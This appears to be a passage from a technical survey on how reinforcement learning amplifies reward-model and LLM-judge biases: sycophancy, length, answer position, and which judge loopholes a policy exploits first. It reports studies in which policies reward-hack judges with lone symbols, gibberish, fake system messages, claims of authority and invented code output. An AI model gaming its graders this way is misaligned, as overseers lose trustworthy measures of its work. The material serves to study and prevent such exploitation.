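$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

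and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's agreeing and correcting responses. If agreement earns a flat bonus of half a point and nothing else differs, the penalty is half a point too. It brings agreement back to its starting rate but no lower, so a policy that was sycophantic before training remains so.

The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so developers need to identify them. They also need a detector that recognises implied as well as explicit agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit its errors. A separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of resources, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty for all of them. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement on individual prompts can still rise. They did not train a model with either version.

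### Measuring the gap

Their experiments test the earlier part of the argument. They took factual questions with an added sign of the user's view, such as a tentative wrong answer or "Are you sure?" after the model had replied. For each question, they generated 64 responses under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first, then scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Optimisation should at first increase sycophancy on those questions and reduce it on the others. The effect on the whole set therefore depends on how large the reward gaps are and how often the policy already agrees.

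Shapira and colleagues then split the questions by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to a different policy. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest. Some match was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the responses. The test adds evidence that a gap measured on responses one model wrote under instructions carries over to responses another model writes without them. A public checkpoint trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting policy. This fits the theory, but the comparison did not vary the reward's gap while keeping the rest of the training the same.

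The two sets of instructions may have changed more than agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or for how positive the responses sounded, so part of the measured gap may come from a preference for an encouraging style. This weakens the conclusion that the reward models favour agreement itself. The confound matters less for predicting whether agreement will spread, because the covariance condition holds whatever causes the gap, as long as the policy's own agreeing responses have the same style.

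### When preferences do not fit the model

The step from raters to reward assumes that a single score per response can reproduce all the comparisons, which may not be possible with human preferences. For example, no set of scores fits if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which raters favour agreement, with $B(x)$ at about 0.32. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward nevertheless scores agreeing responses 0.07 points lower on average.

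They also prove how much misfit the result can tolerate. If all the win probabilities between agreeing and correcting responses lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the fitted probabilities differ from the true ones by $\varepsilon$ on average, then

$$\text{gap in average reward} \;\geq\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 and raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such comparison, so that $B(x)$ is 0.41. The formula then guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. With a larger error, the gap may still be positive, but the raters' bias no longer guarantees it.

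Reward models can also favour features that raters do not, such as jargon and vagueness. To predict amplification, it is therefore safer to measure the gap in the finished judge's scores than to infer it from the raters' preferences.

### Finite training

Real training also stops before it reaches the best policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when the reward varies little across the starting policy's responses. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance. The same judge can therefore change different policies at very different speeds. If the half-point bonus for headings were the only source of variation, the variance would be 0.04 when 20% of the starting policy's responses have headings and about 0.00025 when 0.1% do.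 The lower bound on training time would be about 5.4 times as high in the second case.

When the KL penalty is weak, stopping training early may limit a feature's growth more than the KL coefficient β does. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward is enough to concentrate a policy on a few outcomes, and the KL penalty only opposes this concentration.

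The order in which features grow can also differ from the order the best policy would suggest. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. If no two responses share features, training pushes up each response's log-probability, before normalisation, at a rate equal to

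$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\,\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A response that scores below average gets no upward push, even if the judge has scored it too generously.

Suppose ordinary responses earn 0, a flaw in 20% of responses earns 0.4, and another flaw in 1% of responses earns 1. The average reward is 0.09. The initial push towards each flaw is its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average. This is 0.062 for the common flaw and 0.009 for the rare one, so training at first favours the common flaw almost sevenfold. However, the best policy at β = 0.1 produces the rare flaw about twenty times as often as the common one. If training stops early, the policy may exploit only the flaw with the smaller reward. Shang and colleagues prove that a moderately rewarded response can delay training in this way for an arbitrarily long time.

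They also prove that a wrong reward for sufficiently improbable responses has almost no effect on the trained policy within a fixed training time, even with exact gradients. How improbable the responses must be grows exponentially with training time, so this protection isn't permanent. To test the theory on language models, they weighted a reward model's ranking errors by how much each should harm training. The weighted accuracy usually predicted performance after training better than ordinary accuracy did, but it was sometimes still a weak predictor.

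### Exploration

Optimisation can also fail to increase a favoured feature if training seldom samples it, because a policy cannot learn from a bonus it never receives. A feature that occurs in 0.1% of responses appears at least once in about 6% of groups of 64 responses and 0.4% of groups of four. This rarity may explain why the policy did not exploit its bonus in two of Wang and colleagues' runs.

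Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers give more direct evidence on exploration. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers with a GRPO-type method. Their checker graded answers correctly, except that it accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the keyword was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The loss of accuracy tracked the keyword's starting frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage, which is how much responses with the keyword outscore the average. Apart from GRPO's scaling, this product is the covariance between the keyword and the reward.

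The policy learned to write text that looked like computer code, followed by an invented output, rather than just inserting "python" into its usual answers. The checker gave no credit for invented output, but the keyword and the invented output appeared together in the policy's responses. Rewarding the keyword therefore also made the policy invent outputs more often, which ruined its arithmetic.

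Errors with no consistent direction do much less harm. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions reduced Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Correct answers received lower rewards than wrong ones on the flipped questions but higher rewards on the other 60%, so the average covariance between correctness and reward stayed positive. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, which the average covariance does not explain.

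Behaviour may change even when the reward carries no information. A random reward has zero covariance with every feature, so the formula predicts no change, yet some experiments found that training on random rewards improved reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over the cause. One explanation is that clipping in PPO-style updates allows larger probability increases for tokens that are already likely. Other researchers found no consistent gain and sometimes a loss, and they attribute the reported improvements to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. To attribute a feature's growth to the judge, an experiment therefore needs a comparison run that uses the same algorithm without the judge's bias.

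## Response length and answer position compared

Reward models and LLM judges have often favoured longer answers, and many judges that compare two answers also favour the one in a particular position, usually the first. Both biases can be large, but a policy can normally exploit only the length bias, because it controls how long its answer is but not where the training pipeline places it.

### Length in early training runs

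By 2023, several teams had noticed that answers grew longer during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came with the extra length. The researchers trained Llama-7B policies with PPO in three settings. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes ranked answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each dialogue and was told to make one of them unhelpful.

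| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length with reward, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at fixed length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the starting policy's mean reward from the trained policy's. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. If training had only moved answers from shorter buckets to longer ones, the average would be zero. On WebGPT it was 0.02, out of a total reward gain of 0.82.

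The WebGPT estimate is rough because the two policies' answers rarely had similar lengths. A run with three times the KL penalty kept the average at 120 tokens. This made the comparison easier, but the share at fixed length was still only 15%. On Stack, the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less room to raise its reward by writing more.

The result does not show that the extra text was padding, since a 200-token answer usually contains more facts than a 100-token one.

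The data favoured longer answers only slightly. On WebGPT, the longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons, which would justify a bonus of only about 0.23 points if answers came in just two lengths. But even a small bonus can explain most of the variation in reward if the reward model has learned little else. The WebGPT reward model identified the preferred answer in only 61.5% of test pairs, and its scores for the two answers in most training pairs stayed close throughout training. When it scored one answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one, even if people had preferred the other. A slight skew in the data can therefore have a large effect on the policy, because length covaries strongly with reward compared with other features.

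### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything but length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer at the target length earns 1 and an answer half as long earns 0.5, regardless of content. OpenAI models prompted to choose between two answers served as simulated annotators. The table gives each method's mean answer length in tokens and its win rate against the starting policy.

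| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight starting answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models. This may be partly because the simulated annotators also favoured long answers, but that cannot explain the whole result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than PPO with the length reward, but the annotators favoured that text less.

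Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was the reason. A policy can lengthen an answer by repeating itself or by adding description, and the penalty discourages repetition more because it is unlikely under the starting policy. On WebGPT and RLCD, runs without the penalty produced longer answers that won less often, which fits this explanation. Optimising for length may therefore have improved the answers indirectly, in which case the growth in length was amplification but not reward hacking. However, the simulated annotators may have had other biases, so their judgements are limited evidence of better quality.

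### Attempts to remove the bias

Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop answers from growing longer. They raised the KL penalty, rescaled the reward, penalised length and excluded long answers from the updates. Some of these runs failed to increase the reward. In the runs that did increase it, answers were usually shorter than with standard PPO but always longer than the starting policy's.

Changing the preference data had more varied effects. One experiment balanced the data by removing pairs until preferred answers were longer than rejected ones as often as they were shorter, by similar amounts. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148 during training, and the simulated annotators preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on the balanced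 data was 52.6% accurate, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

Another change added pairs in which the losing answer was a good answer to a different prompt, so the reward model had to learn whether an answer was relevant. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation between reward and length without lowering accuracy. The resulting policy wrote 139 tokens on average instead of 230, and the annotators liked its answers about as much as those from standard PPO.

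Later methods tried to separate length from content inside the reward model. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, describe ODIN (2024) as giving the reward model two output heads to separate meaning from style. *Helping or Herding* (2023) studied ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. According to Fein and colleagues, ensembles moderate the overall reward but cannot remove one specific unwanted feature. If every model in an ensemble learns the same slight preference for length, averaging their scores leaves that preference in place.

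Kim and colleagues instead edit the answers. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. They shorten A to about the length of B while trying to preserve its meaning, and check whether the reward model now prefers B. If the preference reverses in more than half of several such tests, they classify the original pair as length-biased. They add the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B as the winner. They also add pairs of equal length in which one answer has worse content, so the reward model has to learn from the content.

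Kim and colleagues report that this reduced length bias in the reward model and made the policy's answers more concise. The method assumes that the reward model's preferences reflect content once two answers have the same length. The new label can be wrong if the reward model misjudges short answers for some other reason, or if the rewriting removes a useful detail. A classifier checks that the rewrite preserves the meaning, which reduces only the second risk.

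### When length is part of quality

A longer answer can be better because it contains a necessary step, a warning or an example. Kim and colleagues allow for this by counting a preference for a longer answer as length bias only if the answer's content is the same or worse. Fein and colleagues use a narrower standard for mathematics problems, where extra words should not make a wrong answer beat a correct one.

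The right length also depends on the task. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a policy against an LLM judge that compared pairs of open-ended answers. The policy improved on several tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, but lost 24–38 points on tests of extracting a short passage from a text. It still found the right passage about as often as before, but put it in a full sentence, which added a median of 9–17 tokens. The score depends on word overlap with the expected answer, so the extra words counted as errors, though a full sentence may be welcome in conversation.

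### Length bias in 2026

Fein and colleagues found a sizeable reversal of length bias in newer reward models. Padding the correct answers to mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 raised the oldest model's accuracy from 49.5% to 83.7%, but lowered the four newer models' accuracy by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. A policy trained on one of these newer models might learn to write answers that are too short.

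The correlation between length and reward also seems weaker than in the 2023 experiments, where it was 0.55–0.72. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts and found an average correlation of 0.10 in absolute value. The two studies used different prompts and policies, so only the large difference between their results is informative. Removing one direction from the reward models' activations reduced the average from 0.10 to 0.04.

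One of the newer reward models had a higher correlation between length and reward, 0.27, on a mixed benchmark. Part of that correlation may come from prompts that call for long answers and also tend to get good ones, and a policy cannot exploit that part.

LLM judges vary more widely than scalar reward models in their sensitivity to response length. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, rewrote pairs so that the worse answer was longer and the better one shorter, then measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. It was 66.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 41.2% for Qwen3-8B and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For seven scalar reward models, it ranged from 12.5% to 38.2%.

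Policies can still change length easily when the reward favors it. In Raj and colleagues' work, the judge scored the policy's answers without access to the reasoning that preceded them, and the length of that reasoning drifted during training. To control it, they added a bonus for the shortest reasoning. The mean length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. A second version rewarded a target length, but it still shortened reasoning by 60% and lowered the score on a mathematics competition test by more than 25 points. They finally chose a penalty that applies only above a generous limit. Length penalties can have other side effects, including more overconfident answers.

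### The slot in a pairwise comparison

Position bias also persists in capable judges. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested judges on pairs of mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in writing proofs, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%, so its verdict depended almost entirely on the order. GPT-4o favoured the second proof. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose among four images, each shown once in every slot. It picked the image in the first slot 52.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected without bias, and still favoured that slot when the labels and output format changed.

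To see what such a bias does to a policy, suppose the judge gives answer $y$ the following reward when comparing it with another answer $z$:

$$R = u(y) - u(z) + b\,s$$

Here $u$ is the judge's score for an answer apart from its position, $b$ is the size of the bias, and $s$ is 1 if $y$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. Policy-gradient training changes the policy in the direction of the average of $R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If the pipeline assigns slots without regard to what the answers contain, the bias contributes

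$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,s\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\;\mathbb{E}[s]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = 0$$

The last average is zero because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one, so the policy cannot make every answer more likely at once. The slot therefore has zero covariance with every feature of the answer.

When answers are placed in random order, position bias adds noise. Similar answers may earn a high advantage when placed first and a low one when placed second, but these effects average out over many groups. If the policy's answers always come first, they all receive the same bonus, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

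Position bias can still slow training by shrinking the extra reward for a better answer. Suppose the reward is the probability that the judge picks the policy's answer, and that this answer is better than its rival by 0.4 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. An unbiased judge picks it 59.9% of the time, 9.9 percentage points more often than it would pick an answer only as good as the rival. If appearing first adds 2 points and the order is random, this advantage falls to 4.2 percentage points. If the policy's answer always comes first, the advantage is 3.6 percentage points, because the judge would pick most answers in that position anyway.

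*Who Judges Matters* (2026) similarly notes that evaluating each pair in both orders cancels a preference for one slot but also weakens the measured preference between the answers. It also describes how to detect position bias from how often swapping the order reverses the verdict. A judge with a stable but noisy preference for one answer, applied independently each time, reverses its verdict at most half the time. A judge that ignores content and picks the first slot with probability $q$ reverses it with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which exceeds one half unless $q$ is exactly one half. A reversal rate above 50% is therefore a sign of position bias, while a lower rate could come from either noise or position bias.

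A pipeline can also create an incentive by accident. If it always puts the longer of two answers first, a judge's preference for the first answer becomes a bonus for length. Similarly, if an LLM judge labels preference data and one model's answers always come first, the same bias can tilt the labels toward that model, and a reward model trained on them may learn to reward its style. Position would then influence the policy through style, which the policy can control.

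### Putting each answer in both slots

Raj and colleagues avoided this problem by arranging comparisons in a ring. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the judge compared each with the next, with the last compared to the first. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair, and each answer appeared once in each slot. If the bias simply adds $b$ to the first answer's lead, answer $i$ receives the total

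$$\big(u_i - u_{i+1} + b\big) + \big(u_i - u_{i-1} - b\big) = 2u_i - u_{i-1} - u_{i+1}$$

The bias cancels exactly, but an answer's total depends on the quality of its two neighbours, so a mediocre answer between two poor ones can outscore a good answer between two excellent ones. The neighbours are assigned at random, so this also adds noise. The method also cannot recover information that the judge never provided. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would give every answer one win and one loss.

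In this run, the policy learned to add words around short answers even though the design cancelled position bias. That fits the argument above, but Raj and colleagues did not run a version without the cancellation. No published run seems to have tested the argument directly by varying the slots while training a policy against the same position-biased judge. An experiment could compare random slots with a rule that puts longer answers first. With a judge that favours the first slot but not length, answers should grow only under that rule.

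Another approach is to keep only the verdicts that stay the same when the order changes. In *When the Judge Acts*, the judge chose the same image in every order for 46% of prompts. Its advantage over random choice was 0.123 on those prompts and 0.047 overall. Keeping only the consistent verdicts therefore made them more reliable, but left 54% of prompts without a verdict.

Rubric judges have a related bias: they favour score options at certain positions in the list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, GPT-OSS-20B favoured options near the start, while Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B favoured those near the end. The pipeline sets the order of these options too. Averaging over different orders reduces the bias, but it improved agreement with people only for judges that started with a strong bias.

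### Option letters and order inside an answer

"Position bias" can also mean favouring options at certain places in a list given in the prompt, and a policy does control which option it names. Fein and colleagues tested reward models for this bias. Each response named one option, such as "The answer is B", and they moved the correct option from A to D. The reward models scored each response separately, so no response was presented first or second.

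An unbiased reward model would be equally accurate wherever the correct option appeared. On school mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 percentage points. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, it ranged from 0.8 to 15.0. The bias also appeared when the prompt listed the options in a sentence rather than labelling them with letters. The oldest reward model strongly favoured the last option.

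A policy can exploit this bias because it chooses which option to name. Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer 1 point more than a wrong one and adds 0.3 points for naming option D. Correct answers still score higher, but D becomes the highest-scoring wrong answer. On a hard question where the reward model gives the correct answer only 0.2 points more, a wrong D scores higher than the correct answer. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on these reward models, so their result shows that a policy could exploit the bias, not that one would. For questions with a known answer, developers can avoid the problem by checking the chosen letter with a program.

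The same reasoning applies to the order of material within an answer. A judge might favour answers that begin with a conclusion, or answers that recommend the first of several options they discuss. The policy controls both choices, so training could amplify them as it amplifies length.

### When the judge is the policy

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train the judges themselves. The judge reads two answers, reasons about them and gives a verdict. It receives a reward if the verdict matches the label. In this training the judge is the policy and the verdict is its action, so it can learn to favour answers in a particular position.

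Suppose the better answer comes first in 70% of the training pairs. A judge that always chooses the first answer gets an average reward of 0.70, while one that reads the answers and is right 65% of the time gets 0.65. Training would therefore favour the judge that ignores the content. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, always choosing the first gets 0.50, the same as guessing.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts each pair of answers in the same training batch in both orders and adds a consistency reward, which a judge gets only if it chooses the better answer both times. A judge that always picks the first slot is wrong in one of the two orders, so it gets nothing, which is less than the 0.25 that random guessing averages. A judge that is right 65% of the time, independently in each order, averages about 0.42.

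The judges were trained on 22,000 pairs of answers, in which the worse answer was either a response to a distorted version of the instruction or a failed attempt at a mathematics problem. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, a verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the better answer with the pair shown in both orders. The 70-billion-parameter judge scored 60.0%, up from 48.6% before training. EvalPlanner, a judge trained with DPO on the same data, scored 56.6%. These gains combine better judgement with less position bias, since either would raise the score.

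Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, which rules out a slot preference. It learned from the same pairs and was rewarded for scoring the better answer higher. *J4R* (2025) keeps pairwise comparison but modifies GRPO to treat the two orders of a pair as equivalent starting points. The paper found that judges were least consistent on difficult reasoning tasks, where they were presumably least able to tell which answer was better. Swapping the answers is also useful without reinforcement learning. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) used both orders of each pair in supervised fine-tuning, and kept a pair only if a separate model gave the expected verdict in both orders.

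Position bias can also shrink without a special reward for consistency. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a judge for ranking two answers correctly and for giving scores close to the reference scores. After training, the judge favoured the first answer less. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge that initially favoured the second answer moved towards choosing each position equally often during reinforcement learning, but the balance varied between batches until the developers added a weighting to correct for position. We should expect this reduction in bias if the training data are reasonably balanced, because a judge can then become more accurate only by relying more on the answers and less on their order.

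A judge may exploit other features of its training data in the same way. Zhou and colleagues trained a judge on pairs in which the worse answer had an added feature that judges tend to favour, such as flattery or a confident tone. They then measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when they added such features in a test. Across 12 biases, the share was 26.9% before training, 20.7% after training on ordinary pairs and 10.8% after training on the modified pairs. Accuracy on JudgeBench was 53.4% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.7% after training on the modified ones.

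The judge may also have learned to treat these features as signs of a bad answer. Before training, it was less accurate when the worse answer had the added feature (61.4%) than on the original pairs (71.8%). After training, it was more accurate with the added feature (77.4%) than on the original pairs (72.1%), which wouldn't be expected if it had only learned to ignore the feature. If the judge now penalises confidence or good formatting, a policy trained against it could learn to avoid them even when they would help.

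Zhou and colleagues' position examples carry a similar risk because they put the worse answer first. Unless other examples balance them, a judge can do well in training by always choosing the second answer. The paper's sensitivity measure would not detect this, because it counts only correct verdicts that become wrong when the better answer moves from first to second. However, the judge's score on RewardBench, a general test that required the right verdict in both orders, rose from 68.3% to 79.7%, so it cannot have been choosing by position on most pairs.

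## Predicting which judge flaw a policy exploits first

A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicts whether a policy will exploit it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. A program compared each answer with the reference solution, and a small LLM judge rechecked the answers the program rejected. After the researchers fine-tuned the judge for this task, the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

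After about 450 training steps, the policy began to hack the improved judge by submitting single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. It never hacked the original judge, although that judge also accepted such non-answers more than 20% of the time in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws.

Egashira and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a checker that accepted arithmetic answers close to the correct one. When the checker accepted only close answers above the correct one, or only those below it, it made fewer errors at the start of training, but the policy ended up less accurate.

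### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict exploitation from two quantities that developers can measure before training. A pattern's propensity, $\hat p$, is how often the starting policy produces it. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the judge accepts it as a correct answer. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, the pattern's exposure is

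$$N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

which is the number of rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start.

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 30% of the time earns an average of 256 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 3.1 rewards per step. Another pattern appears in 1.2% of responses but fools the judge 90% of the time, so it earns 2.8. Exposure therefore predicts that the policy will exploit the first pattern sooner, although each use of it is only a third as likely to fool the judge.

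If exploitation starts after a roughly fixed number of rewards, exposure should also predict when it starts. Doubling a pattern's exposure would halve the number of steps before the policy starts exploiting it.

### Raising propensity on purpose

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns, including lone symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, fake system messages, and phrases that introduce reasoning without giving any. The policy in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced them by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of them. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step.

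The researchers therefore raised propensity by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They randomly split the patterns into three groups and gave every pattern in a group the same dose, either 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated the doses across three versions of the policy, so every pattern received each dose once. This Latin square design keeps propensity from depending on how readily the judges accept a pattern.

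To measure FPR, the researchers submitted an example of each pattern to each judge on 471 problems. To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 responses from each fine-tuned policy on each set of prompts, about 5% of the number in one training run.

Each of the seven judges compared the policy's final answer with a reference solution. The four core judges included the two that Huang and colleagues had compared and one that the patterns almost never fooled. The other three were used to check whether the results carried over to other judges. Wang and colleagues had deliberately added biases to a judge, whereas this experiment relied on flaws the judges already had.

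There were also two sets of prompts, one hard and one easy. The original policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times.

The main experiment had 36 runs. Twenty-four runs paired each core judge with each of the three seeded policies, once on hard prompts and once on easy prompts. Nine more used the other three judges on hard prompts, and three control runs started from a policy whose fine-tuning data contained no patterns. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The judge supplied the only reward, and there was no KL penalty.

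Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 held-out problems twice. For each pattern, the researchers tracked the share of answers that showed it, were wrong, and fooled the judge. Onset was the first of two consecutive tests in which this share was at least five percentage points above its starting level.

### Which pattern came first

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard prompts and in none of the 12 on easy prompts. In every run with exploitation, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure.

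| Predictor | First exploited pattern named | AUROC, core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's overall accuracy, used as a predictor, had an AUROC of only 0.379, worse than chance.

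Exposure's AUROC is modestly higher than FPR's, by 0.037 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.055). Most of the comparisons are easy. The policy exploited only nine of the 336 run-pattern pairs in the 24 core runs, and FPR alone already rules out many pairs because a judge that always rejects a pattern gives no reward for it.

Exposure has a clearer lead on the harder test of predicting which pattern a policy exploits first. In five of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity. The runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would.

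The doses chosen also affect how well each factor predicts on its own. The highest dose was about 13 times the lowest. If natural propensities differ by factors of hundreds, propensity alone might predict much better than it did here.

The results also fit a finding that Huang and colleagues left unexplained. Their fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and an empty introduction to reasoning on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original judge. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same seeded policies against both judges on hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, which was the only run where the original judge gave any pattern a high exposure. Since the starting policies were the same, the difference in FPR is enough to explain this result. It does not explain how the unseeded policy in the earlier study began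 producing the patterns.

Exposure also predicted exploitation well for the three judges outside the core set. Every pattern exploited in the core runs had an exposure of at least 1.92, and this threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other judges. Exposure identified the first exploited pattern in all five runs where exploitation occurred, while FPR alone identified it in three. The difference in AUROC between the two measures was smaller for these judges than for the core set, at 0.017, and was not statistically significant.

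### How soon exploitation begins

Higher exposure also meant earlier onset. The fitted relation for the first exploited patterns was

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03 \log x$$

where $t$ is the onset step and $x$ is the exposure. A slope of −1 would mean that doubling exposure exactly halves the time to onset. For the two patterns in the earlier example, with exposures of 3.1 and 2.8, the formula predicts onset at about steps 89 and 99. That gap is no longer than the interval between two tests, so nearly equal exposures give little basis for picking a winner.

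The number of rewards before onset varied from 234 to 804 across the exploited patterns. Patterns also became more common before onset, so the first ones exploited earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate predicted from their initial exposure.

The formula applies to one training recipe. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 coding runs in which the policy could cheat, and defined onset as the first step at which it cheated in at least half of its responses. Policies that cheated more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

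Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how rewarded behaviours spread. On eight recipes not used to build it, its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%. These findings are consistent with the results on exposure, which compare patterns within a run, where the recipe is constant. But a developer who changes the recipe cannot expect the same timing formula to hold.

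### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. Six of these runs used policies with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In each pair, the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs. The table gives each pattern's propensity and FPR, with exposures in the same order.

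| Exploited first | Other seeded pattern | Exposures | Predicted onset (90% window) | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority (2.1%, 61%) | Unsupported explanation (0.6%, 90%) | 3.33, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Claim of authority (2.2%, 61%) | Unsupported explanation (0.4%, 90%) | 3.37, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| Lone symbol (2.5%, 69%) | Empty introduction (0.7%, 86%) | 4.33, 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
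| Lone symbol (2.6%, 69%) | Empty introduction (0.6%, 86%) | 4.55, 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Unsupported explanation (1.4%, 90%) | Fake system message (1.9%, 30%) | 3.23, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Unsupported explanation (1.6%, 90%) | Fake system message (2.0%, 30%) | 3.66, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

Predictions based on FPR alone would have been wrong about which pattern came first in the first four runs, and those based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the last two. In all six runs, exploitation began within the predicted window but earlier than the central prediction.

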